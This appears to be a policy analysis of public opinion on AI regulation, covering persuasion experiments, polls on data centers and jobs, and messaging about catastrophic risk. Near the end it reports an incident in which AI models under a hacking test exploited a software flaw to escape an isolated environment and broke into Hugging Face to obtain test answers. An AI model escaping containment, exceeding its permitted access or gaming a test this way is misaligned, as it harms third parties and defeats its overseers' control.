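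Even a long conversation loses most of its effect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people discussed issues other than AI policy with either a chatbot or a skilled human persuader. In a September 2026 follow-up, months after most of the conversations, about 14% of the chatbots' original effect remained, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

However, *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press*, a study of newspaper coverage, cites a systematic review that concluded that the effects of news framing persist beyond the first exposure. This finding doesn't rule out the effects becoming much weaker over time.

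The effects of these messages fade, which makes it harder to believe Sacks's claim that donors manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Concern jumped in 2023 and has stayed at about the same level since. If campaigners had caused the jump with messages like these, they would have had to keep repeating them to nearly everyone for three years to sustain it.

### From one text to a campaign

Experiments like these exaggerate what a campaign can do, because they make everyone read the message, usually with care, and ask for an opinion minutes later. If a campaign showed the pessimistic statement to three people in ten, and all of them read it as closely as the respondents did, demand for intervention would rise by about 2 points. If 14% of that effect remained months later, as in the chatbot experiments, the increase would be about 0.3 points by election day. These estimates also assume that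 nobody replies to the campaign. When people read the pessimistic and optimistic cases together, in the balanced statement, demand rose by 4.0 points, compared with 6.7 for the pessimistic statement alone.

Unlike the experiments, a real campaign can also repeat its message, use events in the news and recruit politicians whom people already trust. Brodeur and colleagues found that the messenger hardly mattered, but they compared only an anonymous scientist with an anonymous journalist. Laenen (2026), in *Framing social policy preferences*, reviewed more than 160 survey experiments on social policy and found that framing effects depend on the frame, the audience, the messenger and the context. Most of that research has focused on the audience, so there is much less evidence about the other three.

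In *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, Abendroth-Dias randomly assigned 1,310 people in the European Union and the United States to read about disinformation, job losses or children's online safety. The texts about disinformation and child safety influenced conservatives' views of AI regulation more than liberals'. Liberals already supported regulation more strongly, so their support may have had little room to grow.

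Much larger changes occur outside experiments, but they are hard to interpret. At a Harvard talk on whether AI could wipe out humanity, which included a two-sided conversation, the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. But the event had no control group, and the audience was unlike the general public because they had chosen to attend a talk on human extinction and their median estimate was already 50%.

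An experiment that finds no change in opinion may also miss a change in how important the issue is to people. Suppose 64% of people want intervention both before and after a campaign, but the share who would vote on the issue rises from 2% to 6%. A survey that measures only support for intervention would record no effect, though candidates in close races would notice the change. The study of Chilean newspapers cites more than 500 published studies as evidence that news coverage makes subjects more important to the public, and this may be the main effect of AI coverage.

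The design of these experiments makes effects on salience especially hard to see. Everyone in Battiston and colleagues' study, including the control group, answered pages of questions about robots and AI before the statements appeared, so the subject was already on their minds. In the follow-up, about 40% said they had read at least one article on automation or AI, and 25% said they had looked up a political leader's position. The survey itself may have prompted some of this, but people who agree to a second survey on a subject are probably more interested in it to begin with. To measure salience properly, researchers would need a group that was not asked about AI until the end, and would have to ask everyone to rank AI against other issues.

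### Effects beside the size of the majority

In the experiments that asked about government action, a single text typically changed support by 2 to 7 points, far less than it would take to overturn the existing majorities. The optimistic statement's effect would have had to be more than five times as large to lower support for intervention from 64% to 50%. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, support for regulation after the positive text was still about 37 on a scale where zero is neutral. Overturning Gallup's 80% to 9% majority for safety rules would take an even larger shift.

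Changing the options offered shifts poll responses far more than changing the argument. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a ban swung 42 points when the options changed. Respondents were answering a different question, so this isn't a framing effect in the sense used here. But it suggests that opponents of a bill would do better to offer a milder one than to advertise the benefits of AI.

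In the polls, the argument that seemed to weaken support most was that caution would let China take the lead. None of the experiments with published effects on support for regulation tested it. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early survey experiment on messages about an arms race between the two countries, and concludes that anyone warning of the dangers of such a race has to explain the policy trade-offs. A new experiment could give some people the China argument, some the safety argument and some both, then ask them again a month later. That would show whether the split in Politico's poll reflects weak support among the majority or just the wording of one question.

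## Electricity bills, data centers and jobs as reasons for oversight

People who support AI regulation for different reasons may want different laws. Campaigners can argue that AI raises household costs, mainly through electricity bills, or that it threatens jobs. Each argument appeals to about half the public or more. It's much less clear that either leads people to want oversight of AI systems, because a lower bill or a retraining program could satisfy many of them without anyone testing an AI model.

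### How data centers affect power bills

Data centers use so much electricity that they can raise the price for everyone on the same grid. If demand grows faster than supply, utilities have to buy from more expensive power plants. They may also have to build lines and substations for the data centers, and regulators often let them spread the cost over all their customers. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) cites an analysis by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The group identified 130 transmission projects from 2024 whose only purpose was to connect private data centers to the PJM grid, which covers parts of the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic.

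A data center can also lower other people's bills, because it helps pay for the existing grid. If 100,000 households equally share the cost of a grid that costs $100 million a year, each pays $1,000. A data center that pays $20 million a year and needs no new equipment cuts each household's share to $800. If it pays the same amount but needs new lines costing $40 million a year, each household's share rises to $1,200. Who pays therefore depends largely on the rates regulators set for large customers.

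The evidence that data centers raise electricity bills is mixed so far. In *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026), the consultant Matthew DeCourcey says his research found that data centers hadn't driven up prices nationally, although they are linked to higher prices in the PJM grid region. American electricity prices rose 6.7% in 2025, faster than inflation, but storms and repairs to old equipment also contributed.

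In a March 2026 poll of 2,569 registered voters, only 15% named data centers as the main cause of rising electricity costs, while 27% blamed general inflation and 22% said companies were using data centers as an excuse to raise profits. The Center Square's *Many voters blame AI data centers for rising electricity costs* (2026) adds the 15% and the 22% and reports that 37% blame data centers. But people who chose the "excuse" answer were blaming the companies, and some of them may doubt that data centers raise costs at all.

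### How many people oppose them

Three polls from February and March 2026 seem to conflict on how many people oppose data centers near them. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 65% opposed an AI data center in their community and 24% favored one. Gallup found that about 71% were opposed and 27% in favor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's poll, 49% were opposed and 21% in favor.

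The gap exists because Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed construction, and 30% did. In each of the three polls, 70% to 73% of people who took a side were opposed.

Opposition then grew. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61% were against local construction in June and July. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) reports that the share who opposed a data center within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October. In July, America Is All In (2026), a coalition that campaigns for climate action, published a lower figure, 44%.

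| Source | Date (2026) | Oppose local construction | Support it | Opposed among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plautz and Marshall | January | 28% | 37% | 43% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Washington Examiner | March | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March | 65% | 24% | 73% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | 61% | 14% | 81% |
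| America Is All In | July | 44% | 35% | 56% |

The two low figures in the last column are hard to explain. POLITICO's January poll asked about "data centers" without mentioning AI, and about a quarter of its respondents either didn't know what a data center is or described it wrongly, some of them as a place where the public can play virtual reality games. The July memo paired the local question with one about building data centers anywhere in the country, which more people supported (43%) than opposed (34%). Some people who had just supported the general idea may have been reluctant to oppose it locally.

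By October, national opinion had also turned against new data centers. About two thirds of Americans opposed building them anywhere in the United States, and even more opposed them in their own community, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). That poll used a randomly recruited panel, so it deserves more weight than the July memo.

### Whether cost is the main reason

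In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of adults opposed a local data center. Of those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. About 47% of all adults therefore both opposed a local data center and cited electricity costs, which is probably the best single estimate of how widely the affordability argument had spread by then.

However, Quinnipiac offered opponents only those three reasons, so people who disliked AI itself or didn't want a huge building nearby had to pick from the list or pick nothing. *Data Center National Polling* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports a July poll with a similar weakness. ARI is an advocacy group that favors AI regulation. Of the 2,202 registered voters polled, 77% were concerned about higher bills, 77% about deals without public input, 77% about subsidies of unknown cost, 74% about water and 73% about noise.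 Because the percentages are so close, the answers may reflect a general dislike of data centers more than separate judgments about each issue.

To separate the reasons people support or oppose data centers, Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere surveyed 1,000 Americans through YouGov in November 2025. He asked how a large data center nearby would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, and whether they would support one. People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support it than people who thought it would raise them. The link between expected prices and support shrank by about half once Ansolabehere accounted for the other beliefs. The expected effect on quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local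 vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026).

That comparison probably overstates the importance of quality of life, because people who dislike a project for any reason, including its cost, tend to say it would make their community a worse place to live. The survey also predates most of the rise in opposition. Still, its results are a good reason to doubt that cheaper power alone would win over most opponents.

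The January POLITICO poll tested cost more directly by asking people who were open to a local data center whether they would still support one if their monthly bill rose. Support halved with an increase of $10 a month. With an increase of $25, 39% still supported it and 48% opposed it. So a modest increase in bills can turn supporters into opponents. The poll didn't ask opponents whether lower bills would change their minds.

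In a September poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, Americans were also more concerned about AI's environmental impact than they had been a year earlier, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

### The ballot measures of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The side opposing data centers won 40 of the 41 votes, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

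Reporters gave similar reasons for voters' opposition to data centers. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasizes anger over utility costs and pollution. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds land use and local control. None of these reasons concerns what AI systems can do.

These results are stronger evidence than a poll because the votes have consequences. They are also stronger evidence than the 3% who signed a petition in Battiston and colleagues' study, although voting on one more measure takes little effort for someone already filling in a ballot. Such measures probably reach the ballot mostly where people already object to a project, so the results don't mean that 98% of American towns would vote the same way.

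Winning candidates have mostly asked for limits on construction and an end to tax breaks. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that is projected to cost the state $3.3 billion, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state environmental permits in July for up to a year while officials study the effects.

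A moratorium can slow AI development by limiting computing power, but it isn't oversight, because it doesn't require anyone to check what a model can do. A company can also train the same model in another state or country.

### What opponents would accept instead

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll is the best available evidence that opposition to data centers is partly about AI. It offered voters three options for a local data center, two at a time. The option with guardrails put the center's AI systems under rules on safety, security and transparency, and added measures to prevent extreme risks and protect jobs, for example by retraining workers.

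| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or allow with no AI-specific rules | 57% ban | 21% allow | 22% |
| Ban or allow with AI guardrails | 38% ban | 47% allow | 15% |
| Allow with AI guardrails or with no AI-specific rules | 73% guardrails | 6% no rules | 21% |

Support for the ban fell by 19 points when AI guardrails were added, even though none of them dealt with electricity, water or noise. This suggests that people did not oppose data centers only because of these local effects.

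The change has several possible explanations. Some voters may object to unregulated AI and see the local data center as their one chance to say so. Others may have taken "guardrails" as a sign that someone responsible was in charge, without caring what the rules covered. Still others may have liked having a compromise to choose. The job protections could also account for part of the change. The poll can't separate these explanations, and its opt-in sample and pro-regulation sponsor are further weaknesses.

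The AI Policy Institute also overstates one result. It writes that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data center with guardrails. These figures match the pairing in which the only alternative was a data center without rules. When a ban was an option, only 47% of all voters chose the data center with guardrails.

*Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports an October poll in which people became less supportive of statewide moratoriums on data centers if AI companies committed to paying the related electricity costs and reducing local environmental damage. The AI Policy Institute also uses the word "guardrails", but in this headline it means promises about power and the environment, which would not require anyone outside the companies to check an AI system.

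Both AI rules and company promises about bills seem to reduce opposition. The polls don't show which matters more, because neither poll offered people both at once. A better test would describe the same local data center to randomly chosen groups, adding AI safety rules, a guarantee that bills won't rise, both, or neither. If the guarantee reduced opposition as much alone as it did with the rules, anger about costs would be a poor basis for oversight.

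### A coalition or a bargain

Advocates of oversight can hope that anger about electricity bills will bring new people into their coalition. Following this logic, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced legislation that would stop data center construction nationwide "until strong national safeguards are in place" for workers, consumers, privacy, civil rights and the environment, according to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*. The legislation uses permission to build, which the industry badly wants, as leverage for rules on AI. But that list of safeguards doesn't mention testing frontier models, so even this coalition might win a law that doesn't regulate them.

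Public support for pausing data center construction is high enough to make a pause a real threat. WisBusiness' *Poll finds two-thirds of voters favor one-year ban on data center construction* (2026) reports that 67% of registered voters in an August Marquette University Law School poll favored a ban of at least a year.

Distrust of technology companies also links concern about data centers to support for AI regulation. In an October survey of 2,980 adults, 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI and 78% said the same about data centers, so at least 54% held both views (Millman, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). The survey also found that 71% didn't trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society when developing data centers. People with that much distrust may not accept a company's promise to pay for its own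 power, and they may want legal requirements on other things the company does.

The opposing view is that cheaper power will satisfy voters. Politicians have good reasons to prefer this solution, since it lets them help voters without giving up investment. After the midterms, *Voters want relief from rising power bills* (Gioino, 2026) described the Democrats' task as delivering that relief without stalling the AI investment that is helping to drive the economy. Companies have reasons to accept this solution too. Microsoft had already backed Trump's call for technology companies to pay more of the power costs of their infrastructure. For a company that expects to earn billions from AI, higher electricity rates may be a cheap way to avoid a ban.

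Annenberg's two surveys allow a rough test of whether anger about data centers spreads to views on AI policy. Between spring and summer, opposition to local data center construction rose by 12 points. Over the same period, the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, and the share who expected AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%. Chance alone would often produce changes this small. The margin of error for the difference between two surveys of this size is about 5 points, so demand for regulation could have risen by as much as 8 points, but the surveys provide no evidence of a rise as large as the one in opposition to data centers.

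Opposition to data centers also has little to do with how people feel about AI in general. In the summer survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. But the two groups opposed a local data center at similar rates, 64% and 60%.

For now, this evidence favors the bargain over the coalition. A majority already wanted AI regulation before the backlash, so anger about electricity bills can add few new supporters, but it could make existing ones care more. In POLITICO's October poll, people were more likely to oppose than support candidates who favor data center construction, the reverse of January. Advocates of oversight could benefit from that pressure if the same legislation covered oversight and power costs. If utilities and technology companies settle the question of costs first, most of the pressure will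 probably disappear.

### What people expect AI to do to jobs

More people fear job losses than are angry about electricity bills. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 56% in April 2025, and only 7% expected more. Among Generation Z, the youngest adults, 81% expected fewer jobs. Pew's June survey also found that worry about job loss was growing (Park).

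Far fewer people expect to lose their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier, and only 10% were very concerned. The Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* found an even wider gap in 2025, with 10% concerned about their own job and 60% expecting layoffs or fewer workers in their industry because of AI. Annenberg's spring survey found a higher figure, 41% of employed people, but it also counted people worried about cuts to their hours.

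Between a tenth and two fifths of workers see AI as a threat to their own jobs, depending on how the survey question is worded. These workers are more likely to act on their opinions than people who expect AI to harm only others.

Protecting workers ranks near the top of what people want government to do about AI. In the September AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important, roughly the same share as for keeping AI under human control (Fortune). If both figures are about 80%, at least about 60% of adults hold both priorities. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks, and then brought up the *Terminator* films.

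Concerns about safety and jobs call for different laws. Safety testing would check whether a model could help build a weapon or escape its developer's control. A model that passed could still do a truck driver's or an accountant's work, and an employer might be more willing to use it because it had passed. The most direct responses to job fears are taxes, retraining and limits on replacing workers. In the poll that Common Dreams reports, 69% of American workers backed even the least popular idea listed, a tax on large companies that replace workers with AI, with the money going to an unemployment fund.

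### What workers want after seeing AI do their job

*What if you see it?* (Gallego, 2026) connects job fears to AI regulation more closely, through an experiment with about 6,000 workers in Germany, Italy and the United States, from 98 occupations that AI could affect. Some watched a video of ChatGPT doing the task that people in their occupation perform most often. The video contained no argument, so workers could see ChatGPT as a threat or a useful tool.

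Workers reacted to the video in opposite ways, which a comparison of averages would have hidden. If a third of workers moved 9 points toward regulation and another third moved 9 points away from it, the average wouldn't change. The researchers therefore used principal stratification, which estimates effects separately for people the video would make feel more threatened and people it would make more optimistic. Each person either watched the video or didn't, so nobody can directly observe who belongs to which group, and the estimates depend on assumptions about how the video works.

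Workers who felt more threatened became more supportive of AI regulation, automation taxes, trade protection and codetermination, which gives employees a say in how companies are run. Workers who felt more optimistic became less supportive of these policies. The effects were mostly on new policies aimed at technology, and support for traditional welfare programs changed little.

This is the best evidence that a jobs argument can lead people to support rules for AI instead of just asking for money. But in a survey about work, many respondents may take "AI regulation" to mean rules on replacing employees, so the result doesn't show that they want independent safety tests. Workers who feel relieved after watching AI do a task also become less likely to support regulation, so a campaign that shows people what AI can do will lose some supporters while it gains others.

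Other warnings have had different effects. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people possible arrival dates for "transformative AI" ranging from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but didn't meaningfully change their support for government responses such as retraining, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The economists Golin and Rauh instead told American workers how likely they were to lose their own job to automation. This changed what workers wanted from taxes and government payments and made them more likely to say they would join a union. The effects came mostly from people who learned that their risk was higher than they had thought.

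The two studies that told workers about their own occupation or risk changed policy views, while the one that gave a general forecast did not. Three studies are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern would explain why 70% of Americans can expect fewer jobs without much political pressure to act. The policy people chose may also depend on what they saw. A probability of unemployment makes people think about lost income, which benefits can replace, while a video of ChatGPT makes them think about the technology.

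### Why offshoring wins more votes than automation

Politicians have found it easier to win votes by attacking foreign competition than by attacking machines. *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?* (Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in ten countries. Each participant read part of a candidate's speech that promised to protect workers from offshoring, from automation and AI, or from changes in what consumers buy. The researchers also randomly varied whether the speech added populist language, populist and ethno-nationalist language, or neither.

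Voters showed less support for protecting workers from technology than from the other two threats. But all three styles of speech appealed to workers who felt vulnerable to technology. A candidate who campaigns on automation seems to have a smaller audience, though one open to many kinds of message.

One reason may be that people blame the wrong cause. *Misattributed blame* notes that both left and right attacked globalization in the 2016 American presidential campaign, although research links technology to much of the harm to workers. With offshoring, voters can also see that a factory left and a foreign country gained. Automation usually happens inside a company that stays, and many voters see new technology as progress or doubt that a government could stop it.

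AI could be easier to blame than factory robots were, because a few well-known companies make the leading systems and their chief executives have predicted mass unemployment. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, which surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians, found that a significant share of people think AI both harms consumers and replaces workers. A candidate could appeal to these people on bills and jobs together. The experiment on candidates' speeches dates from 2024 or earlier, before American workers' concern about their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%, so it may understate how many votes the issue would win now.

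## Loss of control and catastrophe as reasons for oversight

People who fear that AI could help a terrorist build a weapon, or could escape its developer's control, have a direct reason to want frontier systems tested, unlike people who worry about power bills or jobs. Many Americans say they have these fears. Campaigners for oversight disagree about whether to lead with them, because in several message tests these fears were less effective at getting people to act than everyday worries were.

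### How common the fear is

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of American adults said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned.

People can worry about something they consider unlikely. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, but participants still wanted society to spend far more on preventing it.

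AI is also seldom the first cause of extinction that people think of. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults to list the three things most likely to wipe out humanity in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. About 9% named AI, while 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% pandemics. This suggests that many people express concern about AI and extinction only when a pollster brings it up. It doesn't contradict the American figure, since the British survey is older and a list of three leaves out lesser worries.

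Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Some of the 73% may therefore have had a human attacker in mind. A safety law could cover both dangers, so the split matters more for how campaigners argue than for what they ask for.

### The off switch

In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The poll also found that 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. And 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. These were the highest figures in the poll, and they came from the question format most open to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

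| Format | Questions | Cautious answer | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree with a statement about control | 3 | 82–86% | 6–8% |
| Choose between two approaches to oversight | 5 | 62–78% | 8–24% |
| Support or oppose one oversight proposal | 3 | 59–71% | 13–23% |

Suppose a fifth of respondents would have agreed with any statement. They would account for 20 of the 86 points, so 66 of the other 80 people in every hundred, or about 82%, would have agreed sincerely. If the automatic agreers hold the same views as everyone else, true support for an off switch is also about 82%. Even if all of them opposed one, it would be 66%. Acquiescence on that scale can't have created the majority, but it could explain much of the gap between 86% and the two thirds who typically chose oversight in the poll's other questions.

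The content of the statements probably matters as much as the format. Hardly anyone argues against an off switch, while government review of new models has opponents. The Institute acknowledges that its question didn't specify a mechanism. It lists possibilities ranging from controls on specialized chips to cutting the power to a data center, and a law requiring any one of them would have drawbacks and critics. Hill and Roberts's test with reversed statements would measure the acquiescence directly.

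### The case for starting with everyday harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should begin with harms people already recognize. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, but say that three years of prominent warnings hadn't produced a mass movement. Google searches for "AI extinction" rose in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk signed by well-known researchers and executives, but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when news spread of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

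The paper gives three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of very fast AI progress feel unrealistic. And they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies shape reactions to AI.

A June 2025 survey covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. When ranking problems, respondents put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI.

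The researchers then tested 18 short messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four random messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and most demographic groups ranked them worst or second worst.

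This method stops people from rating everything highly, but it only ranks the themes and doesn't measure how many people each one persuades. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message could greatly lower its score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a single message about a chatbot therapist.

A British trial provides better evidence. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology founder on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition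 for AI regulation, far more than the 3% in Battiston and colleagues' study, though the petitions and samples differed. Social Change Lab had no obvious reason to want extinction to score badly, since it wrote in its funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that it wanted to produce evidence for AI safety campaigners.

Extinction came last in both the American and British tests, but the results for jobs differed. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups suggest a reason for the difference. People cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, often because they saw retraining as their own responsibility.

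The founder also writes that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, citing the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey. Trippenbach and colleagues use the same survey but describe such concern as "holding steady" at around 60%, so the reported fall deserves little weight.

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked for people who would be easy to mobilize. They had respondents place themselves between opposing statements on 15 subjects, then used a statistical model to sort them into 20 groups. The paper recommends two:

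- **Tech-Positive Urbanites**, about 20 million people across the five countries, use AI eagerly and mostly have mid-level office jobs. They are twice as likely as average to think AI could soon do almost everything they do at work.
- **World Guardians**, about 31 million people, are richer, slightly older and socially progressive. They worry less about their own jobs than about future generations, and 60% think there is too little regulation of AI, the highest share of any group.

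The World Guardians are a partial exception to the paper's advice. They are concerned about AI making decisions in war (57%) and politics (54%), so a message about large-scale danger might work better on them than the average scores suggest.

### Whether that support would reach frontier AI

The main objection to this strategy is that a campaign about children and chatbots may win age limits and then stop. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves warn that such campaigns "could stall at shallow interventions," such as parental controls or content warnings, that calm the public without creating any capacity to check AI systems. They argue that campaigners should therefore present each harm as a sign that AI needs general rules. The death of a teenager could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, and these could later cover larger dangers.

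The founder offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The campaign for it drew on the death of Molly Russell, a teenager, which a coroner linked partly to online content. The law regulates online platforms broadly. But the founder calls the step from everyday harms to rules on frontier AI "unproven."

Some advocates want to be explicit about the worst danger, extinction, from the start. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he recalls advising the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required, roughly, that AI companies file annual safety reports. He wanted the bill to mention extinction explicitly and have strong enforcement. Legislators weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it.

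A friend of Soares who helped write the bill thought a slightly weaker version might have survived. Soares disagreed, pointing to opponents such as Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China. Opponents can make that objection to a weak bill as easily as to a strong one, and supporters who never mention catastrophe give up the one danger that might outweigh losing a race. We can't tell from one vetoed bill which of the two friends was right.

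This dispute over messages is partly about which law would be enough. MIRI (2024) wants the major powers to stop frontier AI development worldwide and believes that nothing less will prevent human extinction. Worry about jobs or chatbots could hardly justify a worldwide halt, so MIRI has to make the case for catastrophe. Someone who would be satisfied with independent safety tests has more choice about which concern to raise first.

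Which message works also depends on the audience. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, says people were wrong to advise his campaign group, ControlAI, to focus on "current issues". The group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 backed its campaign on extinction risk and binding regulation. That rate is high, although backing a campaign commits a lawmaker to little, and those who accept a briefing are probably more sympathetic. The result also doesn't contradict the message tests, which measured ordinary people's responses. The founder who wants to start with everyday harms praises ControlAI's work with lawmakers.

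Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* raises a concern about public fear that has no outlet. It suggests that a violent attack inspired by warnings of AI catastrophe may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing Social Implications of AI Toolkit* (2026) gives another objection to stories about AI as an autonomous threat, which is that they, like stories about inevitable progress, hide the fact that people build AI and decide how to use it. This emphasis on human decisions fits Quinnipiac's poll, in which 52% worried more about human misuse. Campaigners could address both human decisions and loss of control by saying that companies are running dangerous systems that nobody outside checks. Neither the American message test nor the British trial seems to have included a message that combines the two.

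### The Hugging Face break-in

Warnings about loss of control were largely hypothetical for most people until July 2026. On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that developers share, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, so it had switched off some of the safeguards that normally limit such behavior. It ran the test in an isolated environment without direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software there and used it to get online. They then worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

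OpenAI concluded that the models were focused on passing the test and reports no sign that they were trying to do damage. This was a loss of control in a limited sense, because the models did something their developer had not allowed and got past barriers meant to contain them. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI could end humanity. Hugging Face's own staff and AI tools detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company found no tampering with its public models.

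The incident also illustrates the objection to starting with everyday harms. It happened during an internal test, and one of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. A law requiring tests only before public release would not have covered that prototype.

On July 23, soon after the break-in, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

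### What the focus groups made of it

Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, ran two rounds of focus groups on AI risk that summer, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20. The full extent of the break-in became known between the two rounds. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in which conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women heard scripts and recorded their reactions on a dial.

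The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in, which it reports had a "sizable persuasive effect." Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified by it. Warnings of future dangers no longer struck them as fearmongering.

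In the first round, participants supported six policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe: government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports, a kill switch, stricter export controls on AI chips, state safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more local say over data centers. This fits the randomized experiments, in which people's beliefs about AI changed more than their policy views. Campaigners may therefore not need to persuade people that AI could cause extinction to get majority support for testing.

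Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

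These focus groups can suggest ideas for research but can't show what the public thinks. People in a group influence one another, there was no control group, and the published summary contains no numbers, not even how many people took part. Engagious also changed several things between rounds. In the August script, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the more popular one that it is dehumanizing. Either change could have made the script more persuasive. Engagious also describes many arguments in the opposing, pro-technology script as weak, so a better case for speed might have had more effect on the groups.

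The reaction to the break-in is still plausible, partly because it agrees with the research on everyday harms. Trippenbach and colleagues think people respond to concrete cases that come easily to mind, and a real break-in is one. If they are right, extinction messages may do badly because they are abstract, and messages about a large danger could do better if they include a specific example.

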